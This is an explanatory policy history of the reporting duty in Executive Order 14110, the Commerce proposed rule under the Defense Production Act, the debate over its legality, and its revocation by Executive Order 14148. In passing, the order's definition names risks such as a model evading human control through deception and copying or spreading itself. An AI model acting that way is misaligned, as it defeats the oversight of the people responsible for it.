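# The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the fate of AI reporting under the Defense Production Act

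## The 2023 order and its reporting duty, October 2023 to October 2024

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), his main instruction to the US government on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the Commerce Department what models they were training, how they protected them and how the models had performed in safety tests. Biden imposed this reporting duty under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a statute from the Korean War. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finished the regulation that would have put the reporting on a regular schedule.

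An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. To impose a duty on private companies, a president generally needs a power that Congress has granted by statute, and Biden relied on the DPA for AI reporting.

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 so that the president could direct industry toward the needs of national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require suppliers to put government contracts first; Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production; and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including section 705, the power to collect information. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. Presidents have used it for much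 more than munitions. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief critical of Biden's order, traces the Act's use from Korean War contracts through the Trans-Alaska pipeline to ventilators, vaccines and baby formula.

### What section 4.2 required

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to put the duty into effect. Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a large general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws,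 and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for end users.

These companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, any training under way or planned and the physical and digital security around it. They had to disclose who owned and who held the model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread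 itself.

A separate, broader clause covered computing clusters. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not the owner trained models.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before it exists. Biden therefore told the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied provisional ones in the meantime. The duty applied to general models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The duty also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in a single data center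 and exchanged data at over 100 gigabits per second.

Section 4.2 did not let Commerce stop a training run or block a release, though White House officials sometimes spoke as if it did. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar." The article also reported that no common standard for the tests existed yet. A company that ran poor tests and reported them truthfully would have complied.

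### Collection without a rule

Commerce could start collecting information without issuing a regulation, because section 705 lets the president gather it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president had long since delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its agency for export controls and surveys of the defense industrial base. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued what it later described in the Federal Register (2024) as a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan at a Hoover Institution event, according to a client note from the law firm Akin, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On January 29, the White House declared in *Biden-Harris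 Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that companies "now must share this information".

The names of the companies that responded are not public. The Department of Commerce, in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), stated that companies had notified it of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and clusters capable of such training, but it did not name the companies or say how many there were. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use." The range is odd for an estimate published eight months after a mandatory survey, though BIS had reason to be vague because it had to keep the answers confidential. The estimate shows that the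 duty was aimed mostly at future models.

The survey's questions are a little easier to reconstruct than the answers because a trade association objected to them. In its letter *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked BIS to put less weight on the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment. It objected that outside evaluators usually aren't in a position to decide whether a model is fit to deploy, and warned that the survey's benchmarks would go out of date. BIS had evidently asked how companies make safety decisions, as well as about hardware and test scores.

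### The proposed rule

A survey collects answers only once, and the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS turned to rulemaking. To bind the public, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, considers public comments, and then publishes a final rule with an effective date. Proposed rules that the government classes as significant, as it did this one, also go through White House review. A rule binds nobody until its final version takes effect, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explained to clients who wanted to know when their first report was due.

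BIS published its draft on September 11, 2024, and took comments until October 11. The draft would have added a new section, 702.7, to the regulations under which BIS surveys industry. Winston & Strawn noted that those regulations required companies to report only after BIS sent them a survey. The new section would have required companies to report without first receiving one.

The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning citizens and lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law together with their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers would have counted as companies. A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out an "applicable activity" or planned to within six months. Applicable activities were training runs of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into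 possession of a cluster above the hardware threshold. Because these thresholds were purely numerical, a developer would not have had to judge whether its model was dangerous before filing.

BIS narrowed the category of reportable computing clusters by raising the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but widened it by dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data center. It also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

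Notices were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to list everything planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. The questions had to cover training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other information bearing on safety, reliability or national security risk. BIS could add further topics. A company had 14 days to resubmit an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer, though it could ask for more time to clarify. After a notice, a company with nothing new to report had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. It could then stop filing until its next applicable activity.

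### A worked example

A training run of 10^26 operations on a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days, if the cluster worked at its theoretical maximum throughout. Real training falls well short of that maximum. At 40 percent use, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The draft rule applied only to training runs and clusters that exceeded its thresholds, so in this example the run is slightly larger than 10^26 and the cluster is exactly 10^20, which would not trigger reporting by itself. Suppose the rule had been in force from the start of 2025, and the developer decided in March to begin training on September 1. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented, but the deadlines follow from the draft.

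| Due date | What the developer owes BIS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | First notice | The run falls within the six months to October 15 |
| May 22, 2025 | Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after BIS sends them on April 22 |
| June 16, 2025 | Completed answers | 14 days after BIS reports a gap on June 2 |
| June 27, 2025 | Clarifications | 7 days after BIS asks on June 20 |
| July 15, 2025 | Second notice | The run is still ahead, within the next six months |
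| October 15, 2025 | Third notice | The run took place in the July–September quarter |
| January 15, 2026 to July 15, 2027 | Seven quarterly affirmations | The developer has no further applicable activity |

The run ends on September 12 if the computing capacity is fully used, or at the end of the month if 40 percent is used. The developer makes ten scheduled filings over 27 months for those few weeks of computing, and the July and October notices can each lead to another round of questions.

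The schedule also had a gap, since a run at the threshold could easily fit between two filing dates. If the developer had decided on the run on April 20 and started on May 1, training at 40 percent use would have finished by May 30, and the first notice would have been due on July 15, more than six weeks later. The government would have had advance warning only of runs that a company had already planned by a filing date, so the meaning of "planned" mattered. Mozilla (2024) asked BIS to define when a project or idea becomes a planned activity, because the draft did not.

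### Did section 705 reach this far?

The order's critics doubted that the DPA allowed any of this. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president demand from anyone the reports and records that the president judges "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can serve national defense. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and establish that no federal agency already has adequate data. Willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

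BIS justified the reporting requirement by the needs of the industrial base. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for settings where accidents kill people, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS's last and least direct argument was that the government also had to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such capabilities.

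In a June 2024 budget hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued to Raimondo that the DPA was for securing munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that "it's not tanks and missiles", but that AI, chips, satellites and drones now mattered in the same way. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), which reproduces the exchange, adds that the Act exists to remedy production shortfalls and that AI had none.

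Neither version of the objection is strong. Congress wrote the DPA for peacetime as well as war, and its definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act requires findings of scarcity or shortfall for the powers to control supplies and to subsidize producers, but Section 705 contains no such condition.

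Mehra's version is more careful. Mehra accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from section 705, but stresses that the section's discretion is tied to administering the Act, and so to ensuring that critical goods are available for defense. In Mehra's view, reports on model safety instead serve future regulation. Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it, and *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel-seizure case, for the principle that courts need not accept a president's view of presidential power. Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find sweeping economic or political authority in general statutory language.

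Part of this argument is mistaken, because Mehra attributes to the reporting duty the order's concerns about discrimination, fraud and the labeling of AI-generated content, and section 4.2 requires no reporting on these. The section's stated purpose is the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. Mehra also concedes that courts would probably defer to a disclosure order framed around foreign threats. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how Biden justified the duty, and less of it is about whether a president could impose one.

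Defenders of the rule answered that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had conducted similar surveys for years. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the rule built on a "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". The law firm Steptoe likewise compared it to a recent survey of the semiconductor industry in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule did have precedents. *Defense Production Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that four departments had requested or completed assessments of the industrial base in sectors such as microelectronics.

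The comparison with BIS's usual surveys is good for some of the reporting duty and weak for the rest. Asking who owns large clusters and who is training large models is close to what BIS ordinarily asks about production and capacity. BIS says its usual surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research, and sometimes include "a few non-standard questions." In the AI survey, the unusual questions, on red-teaming and self-replication, were much of the purpose. The quarterly schedule was also new, although statutory language about requiring "reports and the keeping of such records" does not obviously limit the government to asking once. Congress had also specifically ordered at least one of the earlier surveys. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces the microelectronics assessment to a 2021 defense law that directed Commerce to use section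 705. No such law required the AI reports. On the text alone, the government probably had the stronger argument about clusters and training plans. Its position was weakest on the open-ended demand for "other information" about safety.

### The public comments

The industry associations mostly did not address the legal question. SIIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), all wrote to BIS on October 11. None asked it to withdraw the rule, but all wanted fewer requirements and less frequent reports. BIS had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or some 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. All three associations thought this far too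 low for reports that would require work from engineers, red-teamers, business forecasters and lawyers, though none offered its own estimate. The Chamber asked for annual reports, while the other two would have accepted reports twice a year. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. SIIA also worried about the effect on start-ups, which is hard to believe given how much the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs.

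Some complaints exposed real faults in the drafting. CCIA and the Chamber pointed out that a company could not tell whether it had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still running. CCIA found the definition of "training" unclear. It was certainly broad, covering any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. BIS also proposed to receive highly sensitive commercial information through an ordinary email inbox. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email does little good once an intruder can read the account. Section 705 makes it a crime to willfully disclose confidential submissions, but that does not protect them from hackers.

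The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, called computing power a poor measure of risk, because a large model may be harmless while a smaller, better-designed one is dangerous. It proposed thresholds based on performance, and noted that Commerce's own AI Safety Institute had recommended judging models by their capabilities in draft guidelines that July. The criticism has merit, and the order partly reflected it by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models. But a developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts, whereas it can measure performance only once there is a model to test. Computing power was therefore almost the only workable first trigger for a rule covering the next six months. BIS might have done well to consider using performance to decide which companies then had to answer the detailed questions.

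The think tank's other concern was open-source development, where contributors work informally across borders and it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. Mozilla also asked BIS to consider open source. Few volunteer projects were likely to reach the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, though the Secretary could change it.

Several groups that work on AI risk supported the rule, and some wanted it to go further. Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* welcomed it as "a promising first step". *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outside parties could also report, as a check on what companies reported about themselves. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of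 Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the rule and urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly. A statute would have settled the dispute over section 705. It would also have prevented a new president from ending the duty by revoking the order, which Republicans had already pledged to repeal.

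## From the repeal pledge to the replacement order, December 2023 to January 2025

Trump promised to cancel the 2023 order at a rally about a month after Biden signed it. The rally took place on December 2, 2023, in a community college gymnasium in Cedar Rapids, Iowa (CNN, 2023). According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he said that on the first day of a new term he would cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". He had just accused Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas of using AI for that purpose.

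The repeal pledge began as a promise about free speech, and Trump's reported remarks did not address what AI developers had to tell the Commerce Department. The 2023 order had little to do with censorship. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* noted that it did not address social media moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

Republicans in Congress objected to the reporting duty. By mid-December, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota was telling reporters that his party had concerns about Biden's use of the DPA, according to Axios (2023). In the same article, an administration official described the reporting as "really just an information gathering exercise" and not an approval process. In late January 2024, days before the order's first major deadlines, Politico reported that technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and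 conservative activists were trying to cripple the duty. Rounds, who was drafting AI legislation with the Senate's Democratic leader, told Politico that there was no national emergency on AI (reproduced in AllSides, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024).

### The platform of July 2024

The Republican Party took up the pledge in its platform. Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* records that the Republican National Committee's executive committee voted for the text on July 8 and that convention delegates adopted it on July 15. TIME mistakenly dated the platform to June 8, 2024.

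In its platform, the Republican Party (2024) pledged to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform has two sentences on AI, and none of its twenty numbered promises mentions it.

The complaint about innovation fits the reporting duty well, because the duty was the order's most direct demand on private developers, but the complaint about left-wing ideas fits the provisions on discrimination and equity much better. Under the 2023 order, the White House had told agencies to put safeguards on their own use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and the government had issued a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas extended the complaint to NIST's safety standards,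 which he characterized as an attempt to control speech through "woke" requirements, according to the Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory*. The complaint is hard to apply to the reporting duty in section 4.2, under which companies reported on computing clusters, the protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests.

The party's platform did not name the reporting duty or any other provision of the order. When Defense One asked why the platform called for repeal, the Republican National Committee did not elaborate and the Trump campaign did not reply. Voters could not tell from the platform whether Republicans objected to the reporting itself or would drop it only because it was part of the order.

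### The case for repeal

Republicans made their fullest case against the reporting itself at a House subcommittee hearing on March 21, 2024, which the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* (2024) summarizes. The Washington Times (2024) described the full committee as divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee, argued that Commerce could not keep companies' secrets. Hackers had broken into Secretary Raimondo's email account the year before. Mace's argument was fair, and it grew stronger six months later, when BIS proposed to collect the reports by email. She was less careful about what companies had to report. She told the witnesses that firms had to hand over their "crown jewel secrets" every day, but the order called for reports "on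 an ongoing basis" and BIS later proposed quarterly ones. She also asked whether developers should have to submit all their test data, even on politics and religion, which were not among the subjects section 4.2 listed for testing.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told the subcommittee that a reporting threshold could lead companies to keep their models small to stay under it. Thresholds do have this effect in other areas of regulation, but a training run of 10^26 operations costs so much that a few hundred hours of paperwork, or even several times that, would be unlikely to deter a company. Chilson also objected that the government was demanding confidential documents from companies that might not even have a contract with it. He described the duty accurately, but whether it is an abuse depends on how one reads section 705.

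Industry and investors made broader arguments. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order created complex new burdens for small businesses and might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. JD Vance, then a senator and soon to be Trump's running mate, warned at a July hearing that premature regulation would entrench the existing technology giants, as Fortune reported. These arguments are weak against the reporting duty, whatever their merit against AI regulation in general, because hardly anyone except the giants could cross its thresholds.

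The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz objected to the order's thresholds. In December 2023 Horowitz complained about efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". The order measured training runs in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. In July 2024 the two explained on a podcast why they were supporting Trump. Horowitz read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order, called it a good plan, and said they had discussed their proposals with Trump over dinner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected less to the order's content than to Biden's decision to act alone, which he argued had "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action".

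Some of Trump's allies were already working on a replacement. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described a draft that combined military AI projects with an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". After the election, Thierer told The Washington Times (2024) that he fully expected Trump to repeal and replace the order.

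### The warnings

Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures defended the reporting duty most directly. He told Defense One that much of the order was about gathering information, and that without that information neither agencies nor Congress would know enough to write good rules later. This seems to me the best argument anyone made for keeping the duty. It holds even for someone who thinks the government should regulate AI very little, since legislators also need some facts to decide against a law.

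Most of the other warnings concerned civil rights. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said that agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their own algorithms worked or merely sorted people by race or sex. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told TIME that repeal would feel like "going back to ground zero". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, also expected people to lose protection from biased decisions, but added that it should worry every American if the Trump campaign regarded national security safeguards as radical liberal ideas. The platform's wording could easily be read that way, though nothing in it shows that its drafters had the safeguards in mind.

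Supporters of the order also cited polls. In a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. An Ipsos poll from the previous fall found that over 70 percent in both parties supported many of the order's initiatives, such as standards and tests for safety. Few people would say they oppose a careful approach, and the AI Policy Institute's question did not measure opinion on compulsory reports to Commerce. Still, the polls suggest that Republican voters were not demanding repeal.

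An unnamed source at a technology trade association told Defense One that repeal would probably be "inconsequential", except for its effect on the continuing reports under the DPA, because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. TIME wrote that even losing these reports might have no immediate effect on national security, because most leading AI companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety testing information with governments voluntarily. But this agreement was a weaker safeguard than the DPA reporting duty, which also covered training plans and computing clusters, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise commits no offense.

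### January 20: the rescission order

Trump kept the promise within hours of taking office by signing Executive Order 14148 (the rescission order), "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025). It revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Section 2 of the rescission order lists Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank, and gives only its number, date and title.

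Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking Executive Order 14110. The opening section of the rescission order condemns diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI. The order also does not refer to section 4.2 or the DPA, or specify what companies should do about reports they still owed.

The revocation took effect at once and removed the president's instruction to Commerce to require the reports. The underlying power to collect information remained, because it comes from the DPA, and a standard clause at the end of the rescission order preserves any authority that agencies hold by law. Commerce could in principle have kept surveying AI developers under section 705 even without a presidential order.

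Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders, and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. He gave the national security adviser 45 days, until March 6, to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

### January 23: the replacement order

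Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (the replacement order), published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many accounts confuse it with the rescission order, partly because of the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). The fact sheet says the new order "revokes the Biden AI Executive Order", but the rescission order had already done that. The replacement order itself refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and the notes to the U.S. Code, which CustomsMobile reproduces, credit the revocation to section 2(ggg) of the rescission order.

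The replacement order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also set out how officials should remove whatever conflicted with that policy. Trump gave three advisers 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to write an action plan for carrying out the policy. They were the assistant for science and technology, the national security adviser, and the special adviser for AI and crypto, a new post that went to the venture capitalist David Sacks.

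Under section 5, the same three advisers were to review "immediately" all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the 2023 order, and identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with" the new policy or present obstacles to it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind these actions, or propose to do so. The option to propose matters because an agency usually cannot cancel a final regulation by announcement. As Kaushik had pointed out in July, agencies would have to go through rulemaking again to undo any rule they had completed. Where a change would take time, Trump told officials to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

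Section 5 sets no deadline for the review and does not require the advisers to publish their findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* called it a 180-day review, but that deadline applies to the action plan.

Trump did set a separate 60-day deadline, March 24, for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise two memoranda as necessary to fit the new policy. M-24-10 governed how agencies used AI, and M-24-18 governed how they bought it. Neither concerned reports from AI developers.

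The fact sheet comes closest to giving a reason for ending the reporting duty. It accused Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" and government control over development. The first charge may well refer to section 4.2. If the second does too, it is an exaggeration, because Commerce could ask about a training run but not stop one.

### What stayed in force

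The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done to carry them out. Final rules remained in force, as did the two OMB memoranda until they were revised. An October 2024 national security memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence, which the 2023 order had called for, also remained in force, though the Council on Foreign Relations noted that it too would need re-evaluation.

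Trump also left in place two executive orders on AI that Biden signed in his last days in office. Executive Order 14141, of January 14, 2025, provided for leasing federal land for AI data centers. Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity, included research programs on using AI for defense and on making AI systems secure. Trump probably kept at least the data center order deliberately, because his rescission order revoked another order that Biden signed two days later, on January 16.

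Trump liked the idea of the data center order. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he told reporters (Shivaram, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*, 2025). That week he had stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a data center project that they said could reach $500 billion. Republicans had already told Bloomberg Government that the order matched some of their own goals (*GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order*, 2025). Trump nonetheless rescinded it when it was six months old, in a July 2025 order of his own that also offered federal land (Axios, *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers*, 2025). PYMNTS's *This Week in AI* observed that he had not commented on the cybersecurity order or changed Biden's controls on exports of AI chips.

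The AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that tested advanced models, also survived the revocation. The Conference Board, a business research group, explained that the government had established the institute separately from the 2023 order and on its own legal foundation. Fortune (2024) had reported that the order directed Commerce to create it, in which case the revocation would probably have ended it. The replacement order did not mention the institute, and the Conference Board still thought its future unclear.

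### The first days

Eric Gastfriend, the director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that agencies froze their work on Biden's AI policies after the rescission order, before the replacement order specified what to look for in their reviews. He called the replacement order "a placeholder" until the administration had a strategy. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden science adviser, thought it "backward looking" because it directed agencies to review programs that were already helping people.

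Outside observers disagreed about how much Trump had ended. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the repeal had "little substantive impact", because agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, agreed that the work was largely done but named one major exception, the requirement that companies building the most powerful models share details with the government. They were right to make the exception, because a duty to report every new training run is ongoing, unlike a task such as writing a report on AI in education.

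Companies got little guidance on that point. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the fate of many federal AI efforts was uncertain, and advised them to watch OMB for changes to the rules on government use and purchasing of AI. That was sensible advice for companies selling software to the government, but the alert did not discuss the reporting duty, which had applied to very few companies.

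## What became of the reporting duty and the unfinished rule, 2025 to 2026

Trump's revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports from AI developers, but it did not take away Commerce's power to collect them or formally cancel the proposed rule. BIS had cited the DPA, Executive Order 13603 and the 2023 order as authority for the rule, and only the 2023 order had been revoked. President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13603 in 2012. It delegated DPA powers to the heads of departments, and the Congressional Research Service still treated that delegation as current in August 2026.

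Section 4.2 of the 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, but the companies' obligation to report came from the survey that BIS sent them in January 2024 under section 705 of the DPA. A developer that had ignored the survey could therefore, in theory, still have owed an answer after the revocation, though the new administration would probably not have prosecuted anyone over it. No developer had to report a new training run unless BIS asked again.

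BIS could still have sent developers a new survey under Section 705 and the 2012 delegation. Repeating the survey every three months would have given it much of the information the rule would have provided. But BIS can only survey companies it knows about, whereas the rule would have required unknown developers to come forward.

BIS could also have finished the rule. It would have had to stop citing the 2023 order as an authority and rely entirely on the DPA, which was the stronger basis anyway. The political obstacles were much greater than this legal one. On January 20, 2025, Trump told agencies not to issue any rule until one of his appointees had reviewed it. Eleven days later he ordered them to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. That order exempted national security regulations, and BIS might have claimed the exemption, but it was unlikely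 to get it for a reporting requirement inherited from Biden.

It is unclear whether Commerce kept collecting reports. The evidence that it collected any comes from 2024. That September, the law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024) that Commerce already had initial survey responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. Commerce itself described the notifications a month later. Because BIS must keep answers confidential, a survey could have continued without public notice. It probably did not, given that Trump had ordered officials to look for Biden's AI measures and remove those that got in the way of the new policy.

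BIS has continued to survey other industries, so if it has stopped surveying AI developers, it has done so by choice. According to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers in November 2026 to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry.

### What the review produced

The replacement order had called for a review of everything done under the 2023 order, an action plan, and new versions of two Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda. OMB issued the memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days late. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Like the Biden memoranda they replaced, they are instructions to the government about its own systems. A company that sells AI to an agency may have to disclose information about its product under the contract, but neither memorandum requires developers to report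 training runs.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan presented the revocation of the 2023 order as a step already taken against burdensome regulation, and did not propose restoring compulsory reporting. But it shared one of the concerns behind the reporting duty, and called on the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It assigned this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in partnership with developers.

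The White House does not appear to have published a list of the measures that its review identified as obstacles. In September 2025 its science office asked the public which federal regulations were hindering AI, as the plan had recommended. The Federal Register notice set a deadline of October 27 and received 793 comments. The request had little bearing on the reporting rule, which had never taken effect and so could not be repealed.

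### The rule in the Unified Agenda

BIS did not publish a final rule in the 101 days between the close of comments on October 11, 2024, and Trump's inauguration. The Unified Agenda, the periodic public list of regulations that agencies are working on, still included the proposal in its Spring 2025 edition, which came out late, in September 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reproduced the BIS entries, which listed the AI reporting rule at the final-rule stage.

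The entry, published eight months after the revocation, is weak evidence that Trump's Commerce Department planned to impose Biden's reporting duty. "Final-rule stage" describes where a regulation is in the procedure. BIS had proposed the rule and received comments, so the next formal step, if it took one, would be a final rule. Export Compliance Daily marked new items with an asterisk and the reporting rule had none, which suggests that BIS had carried the entry over.

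What later happened to other entries in the same list supports this reading. BIS also listed rules on terminating certain tariff investigations, on a license exception for re-exports, on routed export transactions and on brain-computer interfaces. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted all four as withdrawn in its summary of the next agenda. Two of them had been at the final-rule stage, like the AI reporting rule.

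Target dates are no more reliable. Export Compliance Daily noted that BIS hoped to propose a replacement for Biden's chip-export framework in August 2025, but the agenda appeared after that month had ended. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13.

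The next edition, the 2026 Unified Agenda, went online on July 3, 2026, and appeared in the Federal Register on August 14, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It contains more than 3,300 planned actions, the most in a decade by American Action Forum's count in *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The reporting rule's status in this edition is uncertain, and no notice withdrawing it has been found.

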